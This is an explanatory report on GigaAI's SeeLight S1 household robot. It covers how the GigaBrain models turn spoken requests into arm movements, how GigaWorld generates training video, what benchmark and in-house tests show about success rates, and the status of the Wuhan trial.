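|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Cleaning and tidying | One subtask, such as one object | 83% |
| Figure AI | Tidying living rooms, folding towels, making beds | Whole task | About 56% |
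| ACT-2 | Folding laundry | One garment | 99.1% |

Another of Sunday's experiments is directly relevant to the S1's demonstration in Wuhan, because it shows that a model that does poorly in new settings can perform almost as well as a better one in the settings where it trained. The company gave versions of its folding model the same final training but different amounts of broad training beforehand. The version with no broad training succeeded 96% of the time in the settings of its final training and 14% of the time elsewhere. The version with all of the broad training succeeded 100% of the time in both. Each figure is based on 50 evaluations.

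The S1 had also practised in its demonstration flat, so a visitor could not have told which kind of model it was using. The robot will not get a month of training in an ordinary customer's kitchen. Liu Shaoshan, the researcher in Shenzhen, told Gong that the industry cannot train a separate system for every household. In a new home, the S1 would have to rely on a short scan and whatever it had learned in other people's kitchens.

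## How do GigaAI's models turn a spoken request into movement?

The SeeLight S1 runs on an AI model that GigaAI built itself, which ProPakistani described only as a "self-developed embodied intelligent model". In June, Dou named two families of models behind the robot: GigaWorld, which generates scenes, and GigaBrain, which produces actions. The launch coverage does not say which version the S1 uses, and neither does BestHub's *How Data and Algorithms Enable Embodied Intelligence Scaling*, an aggregator-site article that lists the GigaBrain-0 series among GigaAI's models for movement.

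The best clue to which version of GigaBrain the S1 uses is a September 2026 agreement between GigaAI and D-Robotics, which makes computers for robots. According to Gasgoo's *D-Robotics and GiGAAI Enter Strategic Partnership* (2026), the two companies will adapt GigaBrain-0.7, which GigaAI published in August, to run on a D-Robotics computer, and will test GigaBrain on several robots, including the S1. Future S1s may therefore run version 0.7 on board, though the robots in the Wuhan flat in June probably ran an older version.

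The basic design goes back to GigaBrain-0, which GigaAI published in October 2025, seven months before the launch. *GigaBrain-0* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model for two-armed robots on wheels, like the S1. Ye Yun and Zhu Zheng, who speak for the S1 in the press, are co-authors of the paper, and the lead author is Angen Ye. The S1 probably turns requests into movement roughly as the paper describes, but GigaAI may have changed the details since.

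### From words to motor commands

Suppose someone asks the robot to heat the chicken wings. GigaBrain-0 takes written instructions, so other software must first turn the speech into text.

The model receives the text together with images from the robot's cameras. Each pixel has four values: red, green, blue and depth, which is the distance to whatever is at that point. Colour alone leaves distances ambiguous, because a small plate nearby can look the same as a large plate further away. To add depth, Ye and his co-authors took an image-reading network trained on ordinary colour pictures and added connections for the fourth value. These connections were all set to zero, so the network at first worked exactly as before, and training gradually gave depth some influence. They also blanked out the depth values at random during training so that the model would still work on a robot with only colour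 cameras.

A vision-language model called PaliGemma 2 then combines the images with the words. It learned to link words to pictures in earlier training, so it doesn't need robot data to learn what a microwave looks like.

Before the arms move, the model produces a short plan, which the researchers call an embodied chain of thought. The plan includes a subgoal in words. For the chicken wings, the first subgoal might be "open microwave", followed by "pick plate" and "place plate into microwave". The model also predicts ten points along the gripper's path across the camera image. It then produces a coarse version of the movement as a series of symbols, mainly because this speeds up training.

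A second network generates the actual movement. Its output is an action chunk, a short series of commands for the arms and grippers. It uses a method called flow matching, which starts with random numbers and turns them into a movement. In training, the researchers take the correct chunk *a* from a demonstration, mix it with random noise *ε*, and give the network the result:

*x* = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

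Here *τ* is the share of the correct movement in the mixture, from 0 to 1. The network learns to estimate *ε* − *a*, the difference between the noise and the correct movement. If the correct value for one joint is 0.6, the noise is −0.2 and *τ* is 0.5, the network receives 0.2 and should output −0.8. Subtracting half of that output from 0.2 gives 0.6, the correct value.

In the kitchen, nobody knows the movement *a* in advance, so the network starts from pure noise and subtracts a fraction of its estimate several times until it has a usable movement. This is more complicated than predicting the movement directly, but it works better for tasks with several good solutions. If half the demonstrations pass to the left of a bottle and half to the right, flow matching can produce either route, while a network that learned the average would drive the gripper into the bottle.

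The motors carry out the chunk, the cameras take new images, and the cycle starts again. If the gripper slips off the microwave handle, the next image shows a closed door, and the model can try again. If the S1 can recover from its own mistakes, it probably does so through this loop.

Waiting for the microwave is harder because a plate of wings behind a closed door looks much the same before and after heating, and Ye and his co-authors describe no memory of earlier images in GigaBrain-0. The S1 must have some way of tracking the heating, perhaps a simple timer. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *GigaBrain-0.7* that this model does use past images to follow the progress of a task.

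The GigaBrain-0 experiments don't test vaguer requests, such as the "please prepare breakfast" that Shen and Du reported.

Speed matters too, because the robot acts on images that are slightly out of date. The researchers built a smaller version, GigaBrain-0-Small, and tested it on a compact computer for robots against π0, the forerunner of Physical Intelligence's π0.5. GigaBrain-0-Small took 0.13 seconds for each prediction and used 1.9 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1.28 seconds and 17.5 gigabytes for π0. Both models succeeded 80% of the time at clearing a table. A robot rolling at 0.3 metres per second would travel 4 centimetres during one prediction by the smaller model, compared with 38 centimetres for π0. A household robot could therefore plausibly run a model like this without sending its camera images to a data centre.

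### Why robot data are scarce

Far less data is available for training robots than the online text used to train language models, because a useful recording has to include the position of every joint as well as the video. Recording an hour of such data usually takes an operator at least an hour on an expensive machine.

To train GigaBrain-0, GigaAI recorded 1,182 hours of robot data, equal to about seven months of full-time work for one operator. Of these, 983 hours came from the AgiBot G1, a wheeled humanoid, and 199 from the Cobot Magic, a two-armed robot made by AgileX. GigaAI also used public robot datasets.

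GigaAI's recordings cover 14 kinds of place, including supermarkets, coffee shops and private residences, totalling 3,100 square metres. The practice floor at the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre has the same area. The paper doesn't name the site, but the match suggests that much of the "residential" data came from mock homes in Wuhan. If so, the model was trained on less variety than the list implies, because a mock flat lacks the clutter that builds up in a real one over the years.

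The recordings also needed subgoal labels. Writing these by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers automatically split each recording wherever a gripper opened or closed. A vision-language model then described each piece using a fixed set of phrases, such as "pick" or "open" followed by the name of an object. Splitting the recordings this way works well for moving plates, but it may work less well for wiping a table, where the gripper stays closed around the cloth from one step to the next.

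Training reduces three kinds of error at once: wrong words or symbols in the plan, wrong positions on the gripper's path, and wrong estimates in flow matching. Robot data could easily damage what PaliGemma 2 learned earlier, because there is so little of it compared with the model's original training data. Training therefore uses a technique called knowledge insulation, which keeps errors in arm movement from changing the vision-language part.

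### How GigaWorld generates training video

The researchers thought that real recordings covered too few scenes, even with public data, so they used GigaWorld, their family of world models, to generate more data. The methods for generating it differ mainly in where the movement comes from.

| Method | Starting material | Source of the movement | Variety it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance transfer | Real robot video | The original recording | Colours, materials, lighting |
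| View transfer | Real robot video | The recording, recalculated | Camera positions |
| Simulation transfer | Simulated scene | The simulator | Object positions |
| Human video transfer | Video of human hands | The person's wrists | Tasks and surroundings |
| Video generation | One image and a text prompt | The generated video | New sequences of actions |

Appearance transfer is the simplest method. The software extracts the depth and the outlines of objects from a real video, and a video generator repaints the scene to match them. One recording of a robot folding a white shirt can become about ten versions with different fabrics or lighting. The joint positions stay the same, so nobody has to record them again.

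View transfer takes more work because the plate stays in place when the camera and robot move, so the arm has to bend differently to reach it. The researchers calculate the new joint angles from the gripper's position, then fill in the parts of the scene that the original camera could not see. Human video transfer uses a similar calculation to replace the person's hands in a first-person video with a robot arm that follows the same path.

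Video generation goes furthest because it creates new movements. *GigaWorld-0* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by largely the same team, describes a model that takes a picture of a kitchen and an instruction such as "Put the gray plate into the sink" and generates a 61-frame clip of robot arms doing this. The clip contains no joint positions, so a second network, called an inverse dynamics model, estimates them from the images. This network receives only the arms, cut out from the background, so that clutter doesn't distort its estimates. The clip and the estimated positions form a training example.

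GigaWorld-0 also builds three-dimensional scenes for simulation, where objects have weight and friction and cannot pass through one another. A vision-language model estimates each object's weight and friction from pictures. Some estimates will be wrong, because a full milk carton and an empty one look identical.

The GigaBrain-0 paper doesn't give the overall share of real and generated data, or the number of generated hours. The GigaWorld-0 paper's summary credits generated data with strong results "without any real-world interaction during training". This is misleading because GigaBrain-0 learned from more than a thousand hours of real recordings, and the researchers added real demonstrations of every task they tested.

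GigaWorld-1, which GigaAI released with Tsinghua University on 15 July 2026, is mainly a tool for evaluating robot models, according to 证券时报's *极佳视界联合清华大学发布具身世界模型GigaWorld-1*. Testing on real robots is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 attempts. In a simulated test, the robot model outputs a movement, GigaWorld-1 generates the images the robot's cameras would then show, and the robot model responds to them. Developers could use this to compare many versions of GigaBrain before trying the best ones on a real robot.

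### How well GigaBrain-0 performed

The researchers tested GigaBrain-0 on six tasks with real robots and compared it with π0. They fine-tuned both models on the same demonstrations of each task.

| Task | Robot | Demonstrations | GigaBrain-0 compared with π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | AgiBot G1 | 300 | 30 points higher |
| Preparing a paper towel roll | PiPER arms | 100 | 10 points higher |
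| Clearing a table | PiPER arms | 100 | Higher |
| Preparing juice | AgiBot G1 | 489 | Higher |
| Moving boxes | AgiBot G1 | 300 | 10 points higher |
| Moving laundry baskets | PiPER arms | 378 | 10 points higher |

Winning all six comparisons is encouraging, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials. If each model had ten attempts at a task, a lead of 10 percentage points would be one extra success. The comparison was also fairly easy, since Physical Intelligence had published the stronger π0.5 six months earlier. Because the researchers fine-tuned the model separately for each task, the results are little evidence of whether one model could do all six on request, as a household would expect.

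Three further experiments are more informative because they test generated data directly. In each one, the researchers fine-tuned GigaBrain-0 with only 50 real demonstrations and varied the share of generated examples in training from zero to 90%.

The first experiment tested the robot on garments that looked different from those in the real demonstrations, which were all white. The researchers used ten garments, nine of them with other colours and textures, and gave the robot five attempts at each. When trained only on real data, the robot did poorly on the unfamiliar garments. When half of the training examples came from appearance transfer, the robot succeeded nearly 70% of the time, and when 75% or 90% did, the success rate passed 80%.

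The second test used table clearing. The real demonstrations showed the bowls in one arrangement, and the test covered ten arrangements with five attempts each. When simulation transfer supplied 75% of the examples, the success rate rose above 90%. The third test also used table clearing but varied the camera position. The real demonstrations came from one viewpoint, and the test covered nine with five attempts each. View transfer raised the success rate above 80%.

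These are large improvements, but the exact percentages are uncertain. If a robot succeeds in 40 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. That range is too wide to tell whether a 90% share is better than a 50% share.

The experiments show that when a team has only 50 demonstrations, adding generated examples is much better than adding none, but they don't compare generated examples with more real ones, such as another 50 demonstrations with coloured garments. If those would have worked just as well, GigaWorld's main benefit is lower cost, which would still matter a great deal to a company that wants its robots to work in thousands of different homes.

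None of this testing involved the S1. The AgiBot G1 is also a two-armed robot on wheels, so the results are evidence about whether the method would suit the S1, but the success rates are less likely to carry over. A command that brings the G1's gripper to a handle could make a robot with longer arms miss it, and the third experiment shows how badly a model can do when its camera moves. To adapt the model, GigaAI would need recordings from the S1 or from a robot with nearly the same body, which might include the Maker H01 if it shares a platform with the S1.

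The tests also changed only one thing at a time, whereas a new home changes the objects, their positions and the background together. The paper reports no separate test in an unfamiliar room. For someone who wants the robot to heat chicken wings, the most useful test would be with an unfamiliar microwave.

### When generated video breaks the laws of physics

A video generator learns what scenes usually look like, and its clips can be physically impossible. For example, a plate might rise even though the gripper closed just beside it. The inverse dynamics model would still estimate joint positions for that clip, and a robot that learned from it might grasp slightly to one side of real plates.

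Ye and his co-authors acknowledge that generated videos contain errors that can harm training, so they score each video for consistent geometry, agreement between camera views, match with the text and physical plausibility. Based on the total score, they use the video for early training, use it for fine-tuning or discard it. They don't report how many videos this filter rejects or how the robot performs without it.

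GigaBrain-0's filter may be unreliable because it uses a vision-language model to judge physical plausibility, and Ma and colleagues later found that such models cannot yet judge physical realism reliably. They asked one to rate how realistically robots touched and moved objects in generated videos, then compared its ratings with human scores for how well the videos matched real robot runs. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.11. They tested a different model from the one in the filter, so the result may not apply exactly. They also showed that training on human scores helps. A vision-language model trained this way gave the same overall score as people for 88% of more than 5,000 videos.

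GigaWorld-0's own results also suggest that physics was a weak point. The team tested it on DreamGen Bench, which other researchers designed, and it was among the best models at following instructions. For physical plausibility, it scored between 0.45 and 0.53 out of 1 in three sets of tests. It ranked last of five models in two sets and second to last in the third, though the gaps were small and all five did poorly.

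Errors also accumulate as a clip gets longer. Ma and colleagues found that over 40 seconds, the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity in ordinary video models. Several models also predicted success too often when the real robot failed. GigaWorld-1 reduces both problems, partly by keeping the first frame in memory throughout, but the researchers say they still need to fix overly optimistic predictions about failed contact. Most of this evidence comes from GigaAI and its partners, but it is more believable than their success rates because a company has little reason to exaggerate the faults of its own approach.

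Outside rankings give a better picture of the newer model, GigaWorld-1. In March 2026, 证券时报 reported that it had taken first place on WorldArena, a benchmark for world models, and scored 16% higher than the runner-up for obeying physics. The runner-up may not have been very good, though.

The objection is stronger for some kinds of generated data than for others. In appearance transfer, the arm movement comes from a real robot that folded a shirt. The generator can still introduce errors, such as turning thin cotton into thick wool that would fold differently, but the grasp is one that worked on the real robot. Simulation transfer takes its movements from a physics simulator, and view transfer recalculates real ones. The objection applies most to video generation, because the generator produces both the movement and its result.

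The three experiments with 50 demonstrations used appearance, simulation and view transfer. They are good evidence that those methods help real robots, but they don't test video generation. To answer the objection, GigaAI would need to train one model with the generated clips and one without, then compare how often each picks up the plate.

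## How often do GigaAI's newer models succeed in tests?

GigaAI announced three successors to GigaBrain-0 in 2026: GigaBrain-0.5M* in February, GigaBrain-0.7 in August and GigaBrain-0.8-WAM in December. Their success rates range from zero to 100%, depending mostly on the test. The models do best at tasks GigaAI chose and trained them for, and much worse at unfamiliar tasks and on some benchmarks from other groups. All of these results come from robots other than the SeeLight S1.

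### GigaBrain-0.5M* and learning from practice

GigaBrain-0 learned by copying human demonstrations, which rarely show what to do after something goes wrong. In *GigaBrain-0.5M*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added reinforcement learning, in which a robot practises a task and learns from the results. It is hard to work out which of the robot's many small movements helped, so GigaAI uses a world model to do this.

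The world model uses the current camera images to predict how the scene will look 12, 24, 36 and 48 steps later. It also estimates a value, which measures how close the robot is to finishing. Each step subtracts one point and a failed attempt brings a large penalty, so when the task is going well, the value is roughly minus the number of steps left.

Suppose the world model expects the robot to need 100 more steps to fold a shirt, and ten steps later it expects 80 more. Leaving out a small discount for distant steps, the advantage of those ten steps is

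−10 + (−80) − (−100) = 10

Here −10 is the penalty for the ten steps, −80 is the new value and −100 is the old value. The advantage is positive because the robot is ten steps further along than expected. The software then converts the advantage to a label, which is 1 if the advantage is above a threshold and 0 if not.

During training, the robot model receives this label and the predicted scenes along with each movement, so it can learn from poor movements without learning to repeat them. When the robot is working, the label is always 1, which steers the model towards movements like those that made progress. GigaAI lets the robot practise, has a person take over when it fails, and retrains both models on the recordings. It calls the method RAMP.

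The researchers first tested GigaBrain-0.5, the model without RAMP, on eight tasks that included folding laundry, clearing a table, making espresso and packing boxes. They fine-tuned it separately for each task. It made juice successfully in every attempt, while GigaBrain-0 succeeded in 90%. It succeeded more than 80% of the time at folding laundry, collecting laundry and preparing paper towels, beating Physical Intelligence's π0.5 by 5, 10 and 15 percentage points respectively.

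They then added RAMP for box packing, espresso and laundry folding, and report near-perfect success in all three. They mainly compared it with RECAP, a Physical Intelligence method that gives the robot model the good-or-bad label but no predicted scenes. RAMP did about 30 points better at box packing and espresso. The researchers claim a similar gain for laundry folding in the paper's summary but not in its results section.

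This comparison is sensible because both methods started from GigaBrain-0.5 and differed mainly in the predicted scenes. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the scenes matter more than the value. On about a million video frames, the world model ranked the robot's progress only slightly better than an ordinary vision-language model, and both correlations round to 0.80. But Wang and colleagues don't say how many attempts the success rates are based on, and they offer videos as evidence for the claim that the robot works "without failure".

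### GigaBrain-0.7 and its three systems

GigaBrain-0.7 makes the world model a permanent part of the robot's software. Ye and colleagues divide the model into three systems but don't number them in the order they work.

System 2 plans in words, as GigaBrain-0 did, and chooses the next subtask, such as "open the microwave". System 3, which GigaAI built from GigaWorld-1, takes the subtask, the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and generates a short video of what should happen next. It passes only the last frame, a picture of the open microwave, to System 1. It also estimates whether the robot is making progress. System 1 combines the subtask, the picture and the progress estimate with the current image and a short memory of earlier ones to produce the movement.

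In GigaBrain-0.7, System 1 produces one movement, and the progress label stays at "positive", as it did in GigaBrain-0.5M*. The model doesn't score or choose between candidate movements. NetEase's *极佳视界发布GigaBrain-0.7，开源第一！颠覆性首创System-3+双塔体系* (2026), a promotional launch article, suggests otherwise when it says that the robot rehearses and judges an action before carrying it out.

System 3 does seem to help. Ye and colleagues tested the model with and without its signals on three tasks.

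| Task | Success without System 3 | Success with System 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Folding clothes | 100% | 100% |
| Wrapping a gift | 0% | 80% |
| Sorting cubes | 40% | 55% |

The robot also folded clothes faster with System 3, taking 75 seconds instead of 107. The gift-wrapping result would be convincing even with ten attempts per version. The cube-sorting result could easily be luck, since 20 attempts per version would mean 11 successes instead of 8.

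The training data grew to 37,257 hours, nearly four times the amount used for GigaBrain-0.5. Recordings of real robots make up 55% of it, data from people using handheld grippers 22%, video from world models 11%, first-person video of people's hands 8%, and simulation 4%. About 60% of GigaBrain-0.5's data was generated. GigaAI started out building world models but now trains its robots mostly on recordings, perhaps because it can afford far more of them.

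The robot recordings come from 16 types of robot, and the S1 isn't one of them. The Maker H01, which looks much like the S1, accounts for 44% of the frames. If the two share a platform, GigaAI may have labeled S1 recordings as H01 recordings. Either way, tests on the H01 are the closest available evidence for the S1.

The table gives the results on the H01 after GigaAI had trained each model on demonstrations of the task.

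| Task on the Maker H01 | GigaBrain-0.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing and washing dishes | 100% | 40% |
| Putting away household items | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Preparing and heating food | 85% | 50% |
| Kneading play-dough | 79.2% | 50% |
| Arranging tableware | 75.6% | 51.1% |
| Sweeping up rice | 45.8% | 25% |
| Sorting cubes | 41.7% | 8.3% |
| Average | 74.1% | 45.2% |

GigaBrain-0.7 had an advantage here because it had already trained on thousands of hours of H01 recordings, while π0.5 came from another company and probably had to adapt to an unfamiliar robot. On a pair of PiPER arms, which are common in laboratories, GigaBrain-0.7 averaged 84.9% over five tasks and π0.5 averaged 76.6%. That smaller lead is probably a better measure of the difference between the models.

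The samples are small, typically 10 to 20 attempts per task. If the perfect score for dishes came from ten attempts, a robot with a true success rate of 74% would also get a perfect score one time in twenty. Ye and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the robot completes the full task, but 20 or fewer attempts scored that way can't produce the reported 75.6%. They may have scored each piece of tableware separately, in which case the rate for a fully laid table would be lower.

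The food result is the most relevant to a household. A robot that succeeds 85% of the time and heats one meal a day would fail about once a week. That success rate is useful progress, but reaching it required demonstrations of the same task on the same robot.

Without any task-specific training, the H01 did much worse. Its success rate averaged 58.3% on three kinds of task that were in its training data: folding jumbled clothes, tidying a couch and disposing of rubbish. On three tasks with unfamiliar objects, layouts or instructions, including heating something in a microwave, it averaged 13.3%, with rates ranging from 0% to 30%. The results on unfamiliar tasks are the most relevant to a family whose kitchen GigaAI has never seen.

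GigaAI also reports 100% success on four other tasks: three assembly jobs and packing a gift box. The robot averaged 30% after ordinary training on demonstrations, and practice on recorded attempts raised that to 57.5%. It reached 100% only after a further round in which people corrected it where it got stuck. GigaAI can apparently make a robot reliable at one job if someone supervises its practice, but an ordinary household would not want to do that for every chore.

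According to 网易, GigaAI also showed a robot doing more than ten tasks in an unbroken take of over 20 minutes. The footage doesn't show whether earlier takes failed.

### GigaBrain-0.8-WAM and the RoboDojo benchmark

GigaAI released GigaBrain-0.8-WAM, a world action model (WAM), on 8 December 2026, along with GigaWorld-Policy-0.6, a model for dexterous hands, 证券时报 reported. In GigaBrain-0.7, one network predicts the scene and another produces the movement. A world action model learns to do both together, so it learns from each recording which movement to make and how that movement changes the scene.

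The announcement gives no details of GigaBrain-0.8-WAM's design. Ye and colleagues describe an earlier GigaWorld-Policy model that learns from predicting video but can skip generating the video when the robot is working. This saves time, because the robot needs only the movement. GigaBrain-0.8-WAM may do the same.

GigaBrain-0.8-WAM came first overall on the RoboDojo benchmark, with a success rate of 38.09% and a score of 44.05, according to the financial news site 金融界 (*极佳视界同日发布两款世界动作模型，拿下多榜单第一！*, 2026).

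Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced the benchmark in *RoboDojo* in July. It has 42 simulated tasks for a pair of arms at a table and 18 tasks for real robots. The non-profit foundation AI MMLab Club maintains the leaderboard, and academic partners are to help run it without commercial funding.

The simulated tasks fall into five categories. Twelve tasks test generalisation, with new backgrounds and lighting and up to 25 distracting objects on the table. Six test memory. In one, an object disappears on a conveyor belt and the robot later has to pick out another of the same kind. The other categories cover precision, long tasks and open-ended instructions.

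A full run has 2,100 attempts, or 50 per task, according to *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026). That makes the percentages much more precise than those from GigaAI's own tests. The overall success rate is the average of the five categories, not of the 42 tasks, according to *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026). Each memory task therefore counts twice as much as each generalisation task.

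The success rate counts only completed tasks, while the score gives partial credit for finished stages. If a completed task earns 100 points, GigaBrain-0.8-WAM's failed attempts averaged about 10, so most of them went wrong early.

A model can lead a ranking and still fail most of the time because a ranking only compares it with its competitors. π0.5 succeeded in 6.93% of RoboDojo attempts, although it did well in several of GigaAI's tests. A 38% success rate is a large improvement on that.

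The claim of first place is doubtful, however. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) printed a version of the leaderboard in October. Six entries were already above 38.09%, led by Q0-Preview at 68.87% and GO-3 Nano Preview at 56.42%, so GigaBrain-0.8-WAM would have come seventh. GigaAI may mean a narrower ranking that excludes some kinds of entry, but 金融界 does not mention one.

Several of the leading entries are agents, general language models that control the arms through software tools. Gao and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to such tools and achieved 69.9% in their own RoboDojo evaluation without writing anything for individual tasks. With a page of written advice for most tasks, the model reached 85%. It had reached only 22.5% with the RoboDojo team's simpler tools.

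This is awkward for companies that train their own robot models, but agents have an advantage in simulation. Gao and colleagues paused the simulator whenever the language model was thinking, so slow decisions didn't hurt the agent's results. GigaBrain-0.7's System 1 takes about a fifth of a second to produce a movement. The agent also succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts on real arms, so its success isn't limited to simulation, but those arms worked at a table and didn't have to move around a home.

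### Which results come from outside evaluators

The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* argues that a benchmark is hardest to game when its own staff run the tests, because companies can't submit their own results. By that standard, GigaAI's best evidence comes from RoboChallenge and RoboDojo.

RoboChallenge is the more useful of the two for judging a household robot because it tests models on physical robots. It has 20 robots of four types and 30 tasks. GigaBrain-0.1, an intermediate model, led its ranking on 9 February 2026 with an average success rate of 51.67%. Wang and colleagues credit this result to GigaBrain-0.5 in their conclusion, but their results section shows that it belongs to GigaBrain-0.1. About half of the attempts failed even though GigaAI had trained on the 30 tasks beforehand.

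GigaBrain-0.7 appears on three simulation leaderboards that other groups run. Ye and colleagues don't make clear who carried out each evaluation, so these results may not be fully independent. The table compares GigaAI's models with π0.5 on the benchmarks that report a success rate.

| Benchmark | GigaAI model | Setting | GigaAI | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboChallenge | GigaBrain-0.1 | Real robots | 51.67% | 42.67% |
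| RoboTwin 2.0 | GigaBrain-0.7 | Simulation | 67.35% | 58.35% |
| EBench | GigaBrain-0.7 | Simulation | 33.30% | 28.08% |
| RoboDojo | GigaBrain-0.8-WAM | Simulation | 38.09% | 6.93% |

GigaAI's models beat π0.5 in every comparison, so the improvement is probably real. But π0.5 dates from April 2025, and newer rivals would be a harder test. GigaBrain-0.7 failed two times in three on EBench, the simulation closest to the S1's job because it includes mobile robots and long and delicate tasks.

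The third leaderboard, RoboColiseum, belongs to AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker that competes with GigaAI and so has little reason to favor it. According to 网易, RoboColiseum has 78 simulated tasks, and more than 40 teams had taken part when GigaBrain-0.7 took first place in all four categories. Its scores ranged from 0.82 out of 1 for following instructions to 0.47 for spatial reasoning. Its lead in following instructions was less than 0.005.

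### How the tests differ from homes

Test organisers usually control where objects start, but in a family home they could be anywhere. RoboTwin has an easy setting with tidy scenes and a hard one that varies the surroundings at random. π0.5 succeeded 70.7% of the time in the easy setting and 46% in the hard one, which shows how much this kind of control can matter. GigaBrain-0.7 did about equally well in both, at 66.8% and 67.9%. This is some of the best evidence that it copes with visual changes.

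That robustness has limits, because GigaAI had trained the model on 50 demonstrations of every RoboTwin task, and a changed background is easier to handle than a new task. The 13.3% average on unfamiliar H01 tasks is a better guide to performance when the objects and the task change too.

A success rate also doesn't show how the robot completed the task. *RoboGrade* (2026) examined about 2,300 videos of real robots at work, from 23 sources. The robots succeeded 58% of the time, but 31.9% of the attempts included at least one retry and 33.2% included a harmful event. A benchmark may count an attempt as a success even if the robot needed three tries to pick up a cup. Retries are fine with a plastic cup, but a family would care a lot if the robot broke a cup.

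Time limits can raise or lower the success rate. RoboDojo lets a robot keep trying until it succeeds or runs out of steps. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) tested an agent called RoboDawn with different limits, after showing it one demonstration of each task. It succeeded 31.2% of the time with 60 commands and 47.2% with 240. A home has no such cut-off, so a slow robot might eventually finish a job that a benchmark would count as a failure, but it might also block the fridge when someone wants to use it.

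Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simulation can't fully reproduce the physics of contact, noisy sensors or errors in the robot's movements. RoboDojo's simulated arms are also fixed in place, whereas the S1 has to drive to the counter and park within reach.

In other respects, a home is easier than a benchmark. A household robot would use the same microwave every day, and few kitchen counters hold 25 distracting objects. GigaBrain-0.8-WAM's 38% therefore does not predict how often an S1 would succeed at housework. To show that, GigaAI would need to publish results for the S1 itself in homes where it had not trained.

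### GigaBrain-1 and the forecasts

GigaAI had promised GigaBrain-1 for the third quarter of 2026, but apparently had not released it by 8 December. It released GigaBrain-0.7 that quarter instead, and 金融界 described GigaBrain-0.8-WAM as the new generation of the series. The company may have delayed GigaBrain-1 or decided that its results did not yet justify calling a model version 1.

Huang Guan, GigaAI's founder, is still optimistic. On the day of the December release, he wrote on social media that the real breakthrough in general-purpose robot models would come within one to two years. He said that language and coding models help with robotics but are far from enough, and that GigaAI's recent results on real robots felt like a qualitative change. He has seen results that outsiders have not, but his company relies on investors, so he has good reason to sound confident.

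Several speakers at a forum in Shanghai in July expected a longer wait, putting the "ChatGPT moment" for robots two to five years away, 董 reported in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*. Yao Maoqing, a partner at AgiBot, defined this as the point when a robot understands open-ended instructions and does everyday tasks straight out of the box. He estimated that getting there might take 100 million hours of data.

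GigaBrain-0.7 learned from about 0.04% of the 100 million hours. GigaAI's training data grew almost fourfold in the six months between GigaBrain-0.5 and GigaBrain-0.7, and at that pace it would reach 100 million hours around mid-2029. That pace would be very hard to sustain, because each round needs several times as many robots or people making recordings. Better methods might reduce the amount of data needed, and Huang may be counting on that. Even with 100 million hours, Yao expected basic success rates of only 70% to 80% on common tasks.

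## Where did the first 100 robots go, and when will families get one?

GigaAI planned to test the SeeLight S1 in two stages, first in housing for high-tech workers and then with ordinary Wuhan families. The first stage began on 31 May 2026 at the Optics Valley Apartments (光谷之寓), apparently in model flats with no tenants. The second was due to start between July and September. A search on 6 December of Chinese and English news found no report that the second stage had begun, and no results from either stage.

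| Date in 2026 | What happened | What GigaAI planned |
|---|---|---|
| 20–21 May | GigaAI unveiled the S1 | 100 robots in workers' housing from the end of May, free family trials in the first half of 2027 |
| 31 May | Testing began in the Optics Valley Apartments | – |
| 5–8 June | A reporter watched the S1 work in a flat | 100 free places for families and a new model, the S2, both in the third quarter |
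| 15 June | GigaAI announced an order for 100 robots | Large-scale operation and advance orders from the third quarter |
| 2 July | Testing continued | Robots in residents' homes, in batches, from the third quarter |
| 21 August | News of a two-legged robot, the Maker L01 | – |
| 25 August | News of a partnership with Red Star Macalline | Robots in furniture malls, with no date |
| 6 December | No report of the S2's release or a family trial | – |

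### Whose homes were they?

humanoid.guide, retelling an article in Fast Company, said that the first 100 robots would go to "employees' homes" and described this as internal testing. That sounds as if GigaAI's staff were taking robots home. But tech360.tv, whose account goes back to the Wuhan newspaper Changjiang Daily, said the robots would go to housing reserved for employees in high-tech industries.

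The second version is almost certainly right. 房 and colleagues name the Optics Valley Apartments as the test site, and the caption to a GigaAI photograph calls it a "future talent apartment". Talent apartments are flats set aside for skilled workers, whoever employs them. GigaAI's August promotional text, published by 中华网, names the same complex. Somebody probably shortened "housing for high-tech employees" to "employees' homes", and readers then took the employees to be GigaAI's.

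It is harder to tell whether anyone lives with the robots. eWeek's *China’s GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into Homes for Real-World Chore Trial* (2026) has a headline that suggests real homes, but the article describes robots working in "model homes". Journalists also described a model apartment in June, and none of the coverage quotes a tenant. On 2 July, 房 and colleagues wrote that the S1 would enter residents' homes in batches from the third quarter, which implies it had not yet done so.

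The dates also suggest that nobody lived in the flat. According to Shen and Du, the robots learned their chores in less than a month of on-site training, but the reporter visited only five days after the official start. GigaAI had probably been using the flat for some weeks by then, which would be easier to arrange in a show flat than in somebody's home.

Beijing Daily's *为了更好走进真实世界 机器人“安家”社区人才公寓* (2026) describes a similar project in Beijing, where the AI company Shengshu Technology (生数科技) has moved robots into two talent apartments in Haidian district to collect training data. The reporter saw a robot scrubbing a cup at the kitchen counter, then noticed a trainer beside it controlling its movements. Later the robot squashed a cherry tomato. Wang Zeyuan of Shengshu explained that laboratories have too little space and their backgrounds all look alike, whereas a flat has sofas, vases and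 toothbrush mugs. The Wuhan flats may serve the same purpose, though this doesn't mean that people were controlling the S1s there.

Nothing in the coverage supports a third possibility, that the robots serve the building, for example by greeting visitors or carrying parcels. The tasks reporters list, such as folding clothes and tidying the kitchen, all take place inside a flat.

The number 100 is also uncertain. 武 wrote in early June that the first hundred robots were already in the community, but the detailed accounts describe only two at work. At two robots per flat, 100 robots would need 50 flats, and GigaAI has not said how many flats it uses.

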